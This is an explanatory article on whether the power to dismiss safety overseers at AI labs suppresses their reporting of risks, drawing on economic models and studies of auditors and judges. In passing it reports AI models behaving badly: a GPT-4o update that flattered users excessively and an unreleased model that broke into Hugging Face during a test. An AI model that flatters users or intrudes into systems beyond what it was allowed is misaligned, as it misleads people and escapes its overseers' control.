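# Removable overseers and the suppression of bad news in AI safety oversight

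## Who oversees safety inside an AI lab, and who can remove them

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, employ people to look for dangers in those models. These overseers may be single employees, teams or committees. They test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards work. They report their findings to managers, and in most cases the same managers are responsible for launches and have the authority to end the overseers' jobs.

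Suppose a safety lead finds a problem a week before a launch. When prompted in a certain way, the new model gives working help with a cyberattack, and a fix would take a month. The executive who wants the launch can dismiss the lead without having to justify the decision to a court or board. The lead could report the finding in full, describe it as a minor weakness to look at after release, or decide that the evidence is too thin to report until another round of tests. A conscientious person might do any of these. The executive may never threaten anybody, and may sincerely want to hear bad news. Does the mere power to dismiss push the lead towards the milder options?

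The lead's candor is at stake. Candor here means reporting the risks one has found, in full and in time, to those who can act on them. It does not guarantee a good decision. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway because its evaluations and user tests looked good, a decision it later said was wrong. If one of those testers had felt the same unease but kept quiet, there would have been no warning from that tester to report.

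### The overseers and the people above them

Safety research teams study how models go wrong in general, for instance whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering reliably predicts what it will do. They need computing power and access to unreleased models, so a head of research can end their work by taking either away. Evaluation teams work closer to the launch. They run the tests required by the lab's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A bad result can delay the launch by weeks, and the team's managers usually answer to the executives who set the launch date.

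Someone at the lab writes the system card, the report that a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, these cards include details of the company's risk assessments. A manager can remove an author from this role without firing them, just by giving the draft to someone else.

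Some labs put an internal advisory group or a designated officer between the testers and the executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee appoints the advisory group for one-year terms and makes the final launch decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes one staff member responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. OpenAI's rules may change. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test, the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

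Directors on a board's safety committee are the most secure of these people, because a chief executive cannot normally dismiss a director alone. They also have the least first-hand knowledge and see the test results that staff bring them, so even a committee that nobody can intimidate may depend on a team that is vulnerable to intimidation.

Banks and other large companies try to close this gap with internal audit, a team of employees who check whether the company's risk controls work and report directly to the board's audit committee (*Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, 2022). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that such a team would give a lab's board a more accurate picture of risk, but warned that senior management can capture it. Few labs describe anything similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)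 graded the published frameworks of twelve companies, and seven scored zero on internal audit, though some may do more than they publish.

Outside evaluators are a newer addition. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI cannot dismiss METR's staff, but it controls their access, and evaluators have little to report without it.

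### Ways to end an overseer's role

Most employees of American companies work under at-will removal, meaning the employer can dismiss them at any time without having to justify it to a court or board. The law makes exceptions, such as whistleblower protection, which bans punishment for certain disclosures. But this protection usually takes effect after the employee has lost the job, and the employee then has to show that the disclosure was the cause.

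Under for-cause protection, the employer may remove the overseer only for listed reasons, such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and must be ready to defend the reason if the overseer contests it. This makes it harder to punish an overseer for an unwelcome report, but also harder to replace one whose work is mediocre, or one whom colleagues no longer trust with secrets although nobody can prove a leak. An executive who is responsible for a launch has a fair claim to choose the people whose advice informs it, and staff who distrust an overseer will tell that overseer less. Tenure protection is any rule that makes an overseer harder to remove, such as for-cause protection or a requirement that an outside body consent to the removal.

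A fixed term can protect an overseer, depending largely on whether anyone can end it early and who decides on reappointment. An overseer who serves a single long term and can be removed only for cause has little to gain or fear from management. If the term lasts one year and the chief executive can renew it, the overseer must rely every year on the person whose launches they review to keep the job.

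Managers can remove overseers without dismissing anyone, by merging their team into another, dissolving it, or giving its work to people with other duties. A rule that a named person can be dismissed only for cause does not prevent this, since that person still has a job. Outsiders may be unable to agree on whether it happened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides accepted that senior staff in several existing teams were now responsible for the work, divided by subject, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

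Motive is even harder to establish, because a lab can have good reasons to reorganise. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a team inside research has less leverage to stop a product. Both could be right, since such a team may hear of problems sooner but find it harder to insist that they be fixed.

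### How removability could reduce candor

Removable overseers suppress bad news most directly out of fear, which can affect them even if no one is ever removed. An overseer with an ambiguous test result weighs the chance that the danger is real against the risk of losing a salary, unvested shares and work that few other employers offer. The overseer may, without lying, choose a softer adjective for the summary or wait a week while somebody reruns the test. If no one at a lab has ever lost a job over a warning, the lab may be tolerant, or its staff may not be giving that kind of warning. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers rest on the same kind of reasoning. Anthropic commits to choosing reviewers with incentives to be candid and to avoiding, for example, teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A lab's own employees are usually in a similar position,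 because they depend on it for their whole income.

Replacing overseers can suppress bad news without making any individual less honest. A manager removes the people who object most often and hires others who object less. The new hires may believe everything they write, but they need more evidence before they call something dangerous. Asking them whether they feel free to speak would not reveal the problem, because they do. Managers can also improve oversight by replacing people who miss problems or raise alarms over trivial ones. Whether replacement improves or weakens oversight depends on what managers select for, which may change as a launch date approaches.

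Removing an overseer also loses knowledge. The person who built a test knows which of its scores to distrust and what the last three models did on it. Without that knowledge, a successor who is just as willing to report bad news may still miss a problem. The board can't tell this loss of competence from a loss of candor, because in both cases it doesn't hear about the risk.

When someone is removed, colleagues hear several versions of why and adjust their own behavior. If the reason is clear and they accept it, they may learn something useful, such as not to pass confidential material to outsiders. If it is unclear, they have to guess which conduct was dangerous, and a cautious person will assume that many kinds were. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, made this argument about their own case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*,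 writing that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". The company defended the dismissals, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

### The trouble with measuring silence

In organisational psychology, *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines silence as withholding suggestions, concerns or information about problems from people higher up. A warning withheld this way leaves no trace, even when a lab keeps records. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to documenting the reports its advisory group receives and the group's reasoning. Those documents can show whether executives ignored a warning, but not what testers left out of their reports.

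Simple arithmetic shows why counting reports does not solve this:

reports written = problems present × share found × share reported

Only the last factor is candor. A skilled but frightened team that finds thirty problems and reports half of them files as many reports as a weaker, fully open team that finds fifteen. If the number of reports falls after a dismissal, the remaining staff may be afraid, the best tester may have left, or the new model may be safer than the old one. The count also doesn't reflect changes in wording, so a team could file every report on time and understate the danger in each.

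Researchers therefore count things they can observe, such as the reports a watchdog issues, the decisions a committee takes, or the opinions an auditor signs, and test whether these change when removal becomes easier or harder. Some compare the reports with later events. Others run experiments, where they know exactly what information each participant had and can compare it with what the participant passed on. Experiments come closest to measuring candor, but their participants risk only a small payment, much less than the career an overseer could lose.

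Evidence from people who spoke up is easy to misread. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation was a discouraging factor in over 40% of cases. But the sample leaves out everyone whom fear stopped, so it cannot show how many there were. It may also overstate the risk of retaliation, if whistleblowers who suffered it are easier to find than those whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem. Accidents give a slanted view too, because investigators rarely look for silence that did no harm. *Employee Silence Is Not Always Consent*, a Rutgers Business Review article that takes the Titanic as its extreme case, observes that silence is difficult to identify until it is too late.

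### Deciding and reporting

Much of the best evidence on tenure concerns people who make decisions, such as central bankers and judges. Most overseers at AI labs report their findings to someone else, who decides. OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, but under the company's framework executives can act without them. Anthropic's officer is closer to a decision-maker, since the post includes approving deployments.

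Evidence that officials with insecure jobs make different decisions is a reason to suspect that overseers with insecure jobs report differently, but it falls well short of proof. Political pressure can change a central banker's decision without changing what the banker knows or says in private. Decisions are also public, and outsiders can often compare them with the facts available at the time. Economists will notice if a central bank cuts rates while inflation is climbing. An overseer who shades a report is usually the person who holds the facts, so outsiders may have nothing to compare the report with.

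Reporting a safety concern might be either safer or riskier for an overseer than making the decision. An executive who can overrule a report has less need to punish its author, which should make reporting safer. But a written warning stays in the files, where a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer may later read it, so the executive has a reason to prefer that nobody write it.

### Inspectors general, central banks and auditors

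Three professions often come up in arguments about lab oversight, largely because they have long records under different rules of removal. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate US government agencies from the inside, perhaps have the job most similar to that of a lab's evaluation team, since both look for problems in their employer's own work. Presidents have removed many inspectors general at once, so researchers can compare the periods before and after. But inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, have a legal right to the agency's records, and mostly review past events, whereas an evaluation team has to judge a product that nobody outside the lab has used. The team's members also tend to be less protected by law, since whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public than for private employees, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*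 (2025) notes.

Researchers can study how the threat of dismissal affects officials by comparing central banks, because laws on dismissing governors differ between countries and have changed over time, and inflation figures show the outcomes. The comparison with AI labs is limited because there is no similar public figure for the danger of an AI model, and because governors make decisions rather than report findings.

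Company auditors report on the clients who pay them, so their conflict of interest is the closest match for the one inside a lab. However, they work to published accounting standards and can face lawsuits from investors. They also have many clients, so losing one client's fee is less serious for them than losing a job is for a lab employee. In American listed companies, the board's audit committee hires, pays and dismisses the outside auditor, rather than the managers being audited. A lab could copy that arrangement, but *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* points out that outside auditors may lack context and that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a chief audit executive inside the lab with some staff from outside, and giving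 each a different level of access to secrets.

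## What formal models predict about overseers who can be dismissed

Economists have long modelled situations like the safety lead's, in which one person knows something, another makes the decision, and they want slightly different things. The main models are not about AI labs and leave out most of what happens in an office, but they are useful for making assumptions explicit. Anyone who argues that removable overseers stay quiet has to specify what the overseer wants, what the executive already believes and how soon the truth comes out. Most of these models give reasons to expect an overseer to be less candid if managers can dismiss them, but a model of company boards suggests that protecting the overseer could make things worse.

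### Advice from an interested expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who observes a fact and sends a message to a decision-maker, who then acts. In AI oversight, the fact could be the danger of a new AI model on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision-maker cannot check the message, which affects both people only through the decision-maker's action. Both want a stronger response to a greater danger, but the expert always prefers a somewhat different response than the decision-maker does. Economists call this difference the expert's bias, and in the model both sides know its size.

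Even a modest bias can rule out full honesty. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example in which the true value is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the expert wants a response 3/16 above the truth. If the decision-maker believed every message, an expert who saw 0 would report 1/4, because a response of 1/4 is only 1/16 away from what the expert wants, while a response of 0 is 3/16 away. The decision-maker can work this out, and so stops believing every message.

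Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) a biased expert in effect reports only a range that contains the true number. Take an overseer whose job is safer when launches go ahead, and who therefore wants the executive to respond as if the danger were 0.1 lower than it is, a bias of 0.1. If every level of danger from 0 to 1 is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the ideal response, the overseer can make at most two reports, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The executive therefore gets the same report for a model at 0.05 as for one at 0.65, and treats both as 0.35. With a bias of 0.05, up to three reports are possible. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the reports carry no information.

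The executive in this model knows about the overseer's bias and allows for it, so the bias makes reports less precise but doesn't mislead the executive. Wolitzky points out that with squared losses, the expert (here the overseer) and the decision-maker both prefer the more informative equilibria, so the overseer would gain from being able to promise honesty in advance. A lab that cared only about the quality of its own decisions might therefore want to give up some of its power to dismiss the overseer.

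However, protection removes only one source of bias. An overseer with a secure job may care about danger more than the executive does, and then the executive has reason to discount the warnings. Colo and Pommey (2026) studied an expert who cares about everyone's welfare and warns parties about damage they are causing together. When there are many parties, the warning usually fails to inform them. A mild fear of dismissal could in principle offset an overseer's tendency towards alarm and make the reports more informative. The theory does not show which bias is larger in a lab.

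The results change when the expert can prove claims about the number. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) considers an expert who wants the number to look high and can prove that it is at least its true value. Experts with the highest numbers prove them, those with the next highest do the same to avoid looking worse than they are, and so on until every number is revealed. Much less is revealed if the expert can prove only that the number is no higher than its true value, because an expert who wants it to look high rarely wants to prove that.

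Testers can often prove a minimum level of danger by showing a working attack, but a tester under pressure to understate danger would rather not. Having to prove that a model is no more dangerous than claimed would force the tester to reveal the truth, but that proof is much harder to produce. By this logic, an executive who treats missing proof of safety as bad news will learn more than one who waits for proof of danger.

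### Yes men

Crawford and Sobel's model takes the expert's bias as given. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) derives a bias from the way firms judge their staff. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A worker estimates some quantity, and working harder makes the estimate more accurate. The manager wants to reward that work but will never learn the true answer. The manager can only compare the worker's estimate with their own, rougher one, and so rewards the worker for coming close to it.

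This works as long as the worker doesn't know what the manager thinks. Both estimates depend on the truth, so careful work tends to bring the worker's estimate closer to the manager's. Once the worker has a hint of the manager's opinion, they benefit from moving their report towards it. Suppose an executive thinks a model's danger is 2 out of 10, and an overseer who knows this gets a test result of 6. The overseer reports 4, which partly reflects the executive's own opinion, although the executive had hoped for an independent one.

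The executive in this example does not object to bad news. An executive who was convinced that the AI model was very dangerous would get reports that exaggerated the danger. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, although it then loses some of their effort. Prendergast's model is about pay, but keeping a job at a manager's discretion is also a reward for a good subjective evaluation. A rule against dismissal without cause would therefore leave much of the problem in place if the same manager still decided the overseer's bonus and promotion.

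Hanson objected that real bosses behave differently from the one in the model. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide their opinion until the last moment, but bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their views plain. Hanson attributes this to the bosses' own superiors, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. If he is right, an executive may benefit most from a safety team's agreement when the board is watching, which is also when the board most needs to hear about disagreement.

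*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) showed that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract can produce both. Cummins and Nyman (2013) found that employees who compete for rank can also become yes men, and that individual contracts reduce the problem. A lab may therefore be able to get honesty with fewer drawbacks by changing how it pays people than by giving them job security. But such a contract has to anticipate what the worker might find, which is difficult when the job is to look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

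Advisers sometimes shade their advice even when they face no threat. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who can reject them all. The adviser has almost the same aims as the decision-maker, but still sometimes recommends the option that looks better when another would be better for both. An overseer with perfect job security might likewise recommend a modest safeguard that the executive will accept, and leave out a better one that would delay work by a month.

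### When officials should be removable

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) asked when the public should be able to remove an official. In their model, an official makes one decision in each of two periods and knows which choice is right. The public knows only which choice is more likely to be right, so that is the popular choice. Some officials share the public's aims and others want the opposite, and the public cannot tell them apart in advance. All officials care about both getting the decision they prefer and staying in office. A removable official faces a vote between the periods, while a secure one stays for both.

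If the official values the job more than the decision, and nobody finds out before the vote whether the decision was right, the official always makes the popular choice. The decision then reflects only what the public already believed, and the public learns nothing about the official, since good and bad officials act alike. When the official values the decision more than the job, the threat of dismissal does not change the first decision, and the vote lets the public remove some officials with the wrong aims.

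Suppose the popular choice is right 60% of the time and 70% of officials share the public's aims. Over the two periods, a secure official makes 1.40 right decisions on average. If the official can be removed and cares most about the job, pandering lowers the average to 1.30, counting any successor's decision in the second period. If the removable official cares most about the decision, the average rises to 1.44 because removal filters out some bad officials. In this case the loss from pandering (0.10) is larger than the gain from filtering (0.04), though filtering would help more with a worse pool of candidates.

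The speed of feedback can reverse the result. Suppose officials value staying in office twice as much as getting their way on the present decision. If the chance that the truth comes out before the vote is below one in four, officials may always make the popular choice. If the chance is above one in two, there is an equilibrium in which even officials with the wrong aims make the right choice, because they expect the public to find out. When a problem shows within days, as GPT-4o's flattery did, an overseer who fears dismissal has a reason to speak up. If a model gives slightly too much help with making a pathogen, years may pass before anyone finds out, and by then the overseer and the executive may both have left.

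Removable officials also have less reason to investigate. Maskin and Tirole extended their model to include the effort of finding out which choice is right, and showed that officials are less likely to make that effort when acting on the answer could lose them their jobs. They concluded that officials with secure jobs are better suited to technical decisions, where the public is poorly informed, learning takes a lot of effort and feedback is slow. Much of AI safety testing fits this description. They also tentatively suggested that monitors, such as the office that audits the US government's accounts, are usually not removable by voters because a removable monitor might pander too, and so would do little to expose officials who pander.

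But their model also supports removability. They argued that removable officials should make the most important decisions, because an official is likely to care more about such a decision than about keeping the job, and the public can still correct a bad appointment. They also argued that officials who are hard to remove should have less discretion. For a lab, this might favour an overseer who is hard to dismiss and has a narrow duty to report, while someone the board can replace holds the power to block a launch.

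The comparison with a lab is imperfect, as Maskin and Tirole partly anticipated. They modelled voters because modelling a supervisor would have required assumptions about the supervisor's motives. Their voters want the right decision but lack information. An executive in a race to launch may want a particular answer, which would put more pressure on a removable overseer than in the model.

### Managers who stop sharing

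The models so far assume that the overseer already has the information the executive needs. In practice, the overseer has to get much of it from the people under review. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version in the Journal of Finance, 2007) models this dependence between a company's board and its chief executive.

In the model, the board advises the chief executive, who welcomes the help, and monitors the chief executive by trying to impose its own choice of project, which the chief executive dislikes. The board does both jobs better when it knows what the chief executive knows. A more independent board finds it easier to oppose the chief executive, so it interferes more, and more still when it is well informed. When deciding what to share, the chief executive therefore weighs better advice against a greater risk of losing control. The chief executive shares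 everything if the board's independence is below a certain level and nothing if it is above that level. Shareholders may then do better with a less independent board, because the chief executive will keep it informed.

A lab's safety team has the same two jobs, since it helps fix models and can also delay them. Tenure protection makes it easier for the team to oppose an executive, which is close to what Adams and Ferreira mean by independence. But a protected overseer can lose access to information even if nobody conceals a document. Engineers may stop inviting the overseer to early meetings, or hand over the model for testing a week before launch instead of a month. Even a legal right to information may not prevent this, as some inspectors general have found when agencies withheld records from them.

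In an extension of Adams and Ferreira's model, a board whose preferences are closer to the chief executive's gives more precise advice, for the reason Crawford and Sobel identified. An executive who chooses a like-minded safety lead may therefore get franker advice than an independent lead would give, although the like-minded lead will also put up less resistance.

The model probably overstates how inevitable silence is inside a lab. It rules out contracts that punish a chief executive for withholding information because part-time directors may not know what to ask for, but full-time testers with accounts on the company's systems have a better idea. The model also treats information as a single item, which is why its executive switches suddenly from sharing everything to sharing nothing, whereas a real executive can gradually share less.

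Another option is to have separate boards for advice and supervision, as some European companies do. If the advisers do not pass on what they hear, the chief executive can be open with them, and the supervisors can be fully independent without making the advice worse. But a chief executive who values control highly will tell the supervisors nothing, so they depend on what they can find out themselves. Adams and Ferreira prefer separate boards only when the chief executive values control highly. They warn that more independence does not improve governance unless the board also gets better access to information, so rules on access matter as well as rules on removal.

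### What an all-clear is worth

A short calculation can combine the gain in candor with the loss of access. It is this reference's own illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a new model is dangerous before anyone tests it. The overseer detects a danger with probability d and reports a detected danger with probability r, which measures candor. There are no false alarms, so a safe model always gets an all-clear. A dangerous model gets one unless the overseer both detects the danger and reports it, so it gets one with probability 1 − dr. The chance that a model is dangerous after an all-clear is then:

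p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 models and 200 of them are dangerous, so that p = 0.2.

| Situation | d | r | Dangerous models among the all-clears | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, full candor | 0.8 | 1 | 40 of 840 | 4.8% |
| Full access, half of findings reported | 0.8 | 0.5 | 120 of 920 | 13.0% |
| Protected overseer with less access | 0.5 | 1 | 100 of 900 | 11.1% |
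| Protected overseer at break-even | 0.4 | 1 | 120 of 920 | 13.0% |

If half of the findings go unreported, the risk remaining after an all-clear nearly triples. An executive who wrongly assumes full candor will act on a risk of 4.8% when the true risk is 13.0%. Protection that restores full candor but cuts detection from 0.8 to 0.5 still helps slightly. If detection falls to 0.4, protection has no net effect, and below that it does harm. Detection and candor affect the remaining risk only through their product, dr, so protection helps if it raises candor by a larger factor than it lowers detection.

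The case for protecting overseers from dismissal therefore depends on how much they hold back now. If they already report 90% of what they find, reporting everything would make up for a fall in detection from 0.8 to 0.72, but not for a larger one. Because withheld findings leave so little trace, a lab's board may not know how much its overseers are holding back.

Detection depends on effort as well as access. In Maskin and Tirole's model, fear of removal reduces an official's effort to learn the truth, so protection could raise d as well as r. Prendergast's argument suggests that protection could instead lower d if the overseer's pay and job no longer depend on anyone's opinion of their work.

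### The overseer's own decision

The formula takes r as given, but r is the result of decisions by people with something to lose. A simple rule describes such a decision. The overseer speaks when

chance that the warning prevents harm × value of preventing it > added chance of removal × cost of removal

with both sides measured by what the overseer personally cares about. Suppose a safety lead thinks a warning has a 5% chance of being both correct and heeded, and would give up $2 million to prevent the harm. The expected good is $100,000. If the warning adds 10 percentage points to the chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost $300,000 in lost salary and $1.2 million in unvested shares (shares the employee forfeits by leaving too early), the expected cost is $150,000. The lead stays quiet.

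An offer from another employer that replaced the salary and half of the shares would cut the expected cost to $60,000, and the lead would speak up. But a good offer also makes it easier to leave without saying anything. Once the shares have vested, the expected cost is only $30,000, so an overseer a few months from a vesting date has a strong reason to wait, perhaps until after the launch. Shares can also encourage an overseer to give a warning if they expect the danger to ruin the company.

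Loyalty is harder to place in the rule because it can encourage or discourage a warning. Someone devoted to the company's mission may care a great deal about preventing an accident and see a warning as a service to colleagues. But attachment to those colleagues also makes dismissal more painful, and it can lead a person to interpret an ambiguous test result charitably, which lowers their estimate of the danger before they have weighed the downsides of giving a warning.

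The rule includes the word "added" because overseers can also be dismissed for staying silent, which gives an argument in favour of removability. If managers want the truth and tend to find out when someone has hidden it, an overseer may be more likely to lose the job by staying quiet than by speaking. The power to dismiss then encourages candor, as it does in Maskin and Tirole's model when feedback is fast. Protection against dismissal would weaken that pressure unless hiding a finding counted as misconduct.

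### False alarms and mistaken overseers

Crawford and Sobel's expert sees the truth perfectly, and Maskin and Tirole's official knows the right choice, at least after investigating. Real overseers make mistakes, and some make many. The all-clear formula allows for missed dangers but assumes that every warning is correct. This assumption favours protecting overseers from dismissal, because it means that any warning a frightened overseer suppresses is true.

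Suppose instead that the overseer raises false alarms about 10% of safe models. With full access and full candor, the lab's 1,000 models produce 160 true warnings and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of warnings are correct. If fear of dismissal suppresses half of each kind, 80 true warnings and 40 false ones remain. Warnings are as credible as before, but the lab has let through 80 more dangerous models and avoided 40 needless delays. Whether that is a bad exchange depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a missed danger. For a catastrophic risk, a delay probably does much less harm.

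Fear of dismissal might also suppress some warnings more than others. Under the overseer's rule, the overseer stops reporting weak evidence first, because reporting it does the least expected good. If most false alarms rest on weak evidence, the threat of dismissal removes more false warnings than true ones, and an executive might reasonably call this discipline. But the early signs of a new kind of danger are also likely to be weak, so they may go unreported too.

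Overseers can also fail to report dangers because they lack the skill to detect them. In the all-clear formula, an overseer who detects 40% of dangers and reports them all counts the same as one who detects 80% and hides half of those. A manager who can dismiss overseers at will can replace the first for missing dangers, but can just as easily replace the second for the dangers they do report.

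## Experiments on auditors, judges and people who carry bad news

A lab's board usually can't tell how much its overseers hold back. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat found out how much pollution auditors held back by sending a second team to measure the same pollution. They also changed who chose and paid the auditors, and compared the reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to commission an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so it can hire a more lenient one next time. As safeguards, the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average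 of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under the new rules and assigned them randomly chosen auditors, whom the plants had to accept. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per plant, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

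The colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, while the repeat readings were widely spread. Auditors who made up a number seem to have chosen one that would pass without attracting attention. A lab's testers could do something similar by rating a dangerous model just below the threshold that would delay its launch.

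The new rules made a large difference across all the pollutants:

| System | Readings over the limit | Readings that auditors reported as over the limit | Share of violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 44% | 16% | 35% |
| New rules | 38% | 33% | 86% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the study's averages and assumes that auditors raised no false alarms. It corresponds to dr in the all-clear formula, the share of dangers that an overseer both detects and reports, because an auditor who never took a sample had no result to hide. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

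Better reports also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants where the regulator was likely to act on them.

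The experiment cannot show how much of this came from ending the plants' power to replace their auditors, because the new rules also gave auditors higher fees, repeat measurements and, later, pay for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and doubted that some would work alone. Repeat measurements would do little, for example, if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more business. Pay for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began, but that comparison was not randomized.

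The new rules in Gujarat left auditors' jobs insecure. The researchers reassigned the work each year, and the regulator could still disqualify an auditor. The repeat measurements probably made that threat more credible. The rules moved control of auditors' income from the plants to people who wanted accurate readings. A lab could copy this by having its board appoint and pay the testers, and having outsiders repeat a fifth of their tests. Giving testers permanent jobs would be a different reform, and the Gujarat results provide little evidence about it.

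The repeat measurements would also be harder for an AI lab to copy. Two competent chemists should get similar readings from the same outlet pipe. Outsiders can rerun a scripted test of an AI model, but even competent testers may disagree about whether a model that misled a user in the test would do so in normal use.

### Reporting to the board or to management

A company can have its internal auditors report to the board's audit committee instead of to management. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment that compared the two arrangements, using 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors gave lower estimates of fraud risk when they reported to the committee than when they reported to management. They also felt more personally threatened by having to report a high risk directly to the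 committee. Rules that require auditors to report to the committee are meant to make them more willing to disclose such risks.

American audit committees gained much more authority over internal auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and Norman and colleagues concluded that the committee itself can threaten auditors' independence. This suggests that a line to the board may not be enough to make overseers candid, and it fits the broader idea that people soften reports to those with power over them. Managers may also be part of the reason auditors soften reports to the committee. Telling a manager about a problem gives the manager a chance to fix it quietly, while telling the committee can look like an accusation against people the auditor works with every day.

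The auditors probably softened the risk estimates they gave the committee, since they felt more threatened by it than by management. But the estimates had no known right answer, so the auditors might instead have been accurate with the committee and exaggerated the risk when they reported to management.

*The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship* (Boyle, 2012) found a different result. Internal auditors rated the risk of weak financial controls higher when their head of department reported mainly to the chair of the audit committee, though the effect on their fraud risk ratings was only marginally significant. The results may differ because Boyle varied whom the head of department answered to, while the threat in the earlier study came from taking bad news to the committee directly. If so, a junior tester at a lab might be more candid with a boss who answers to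 the board than with the board itself.

Auditors' career plans may matter as much as reporting lines. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where people spend a few years before moving into management. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about an investment. In departments that trained future managers, auditors who reported to management gave risk assessments that followed management's preferences. Reporting lines made no significant difference in other departments. But Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, found no significant difference between trainee managers and career auditors, whether they reported to the audit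 committee's chair or to the chief financial officer.

*Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014) found in an experiment that internal auditors may be less likely to tell their superior about a fraud if they are in line for a management job. The size of the fraud, 1% or 30% of the company's net income, made no difference. Participants strongly believed that auditors had a duty to report fraud, whatever their career prospects. Eller inferred that ambition made auditors less willing to do what they knew they should. However, participants did not expect reporting a large fraud to harm a future manager more than anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

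If Eller is right about ambition, a safety tester who hopes to lead a product team has a reason to please that team's managers even if nobody can fire the tester. A lab could bar testers from moving to teams whose models they had recently reviewed, though this might put off good candidates.

Some subjects may also be harder to report than others, whoever receives the report. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) found that internal auditors were less likely to rate a bad "tone at the top" as a serious weakness than a flaw in a particular process. A lab's testers may likewise find it easier to report a broken safeguard than to report an executive who keeps ignoring broken safeguards.

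### Judges who face re-election

Many American judges must win a vote to keep their jobs, and they know the date years in advance. Researchers can therefore compare how judges decide similar cases soon after one vote and shortly before the next. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Huber and Gordon studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Sitting judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. Sentences grew longer as a judge's vote approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect, or about 30 to 45 days per case.

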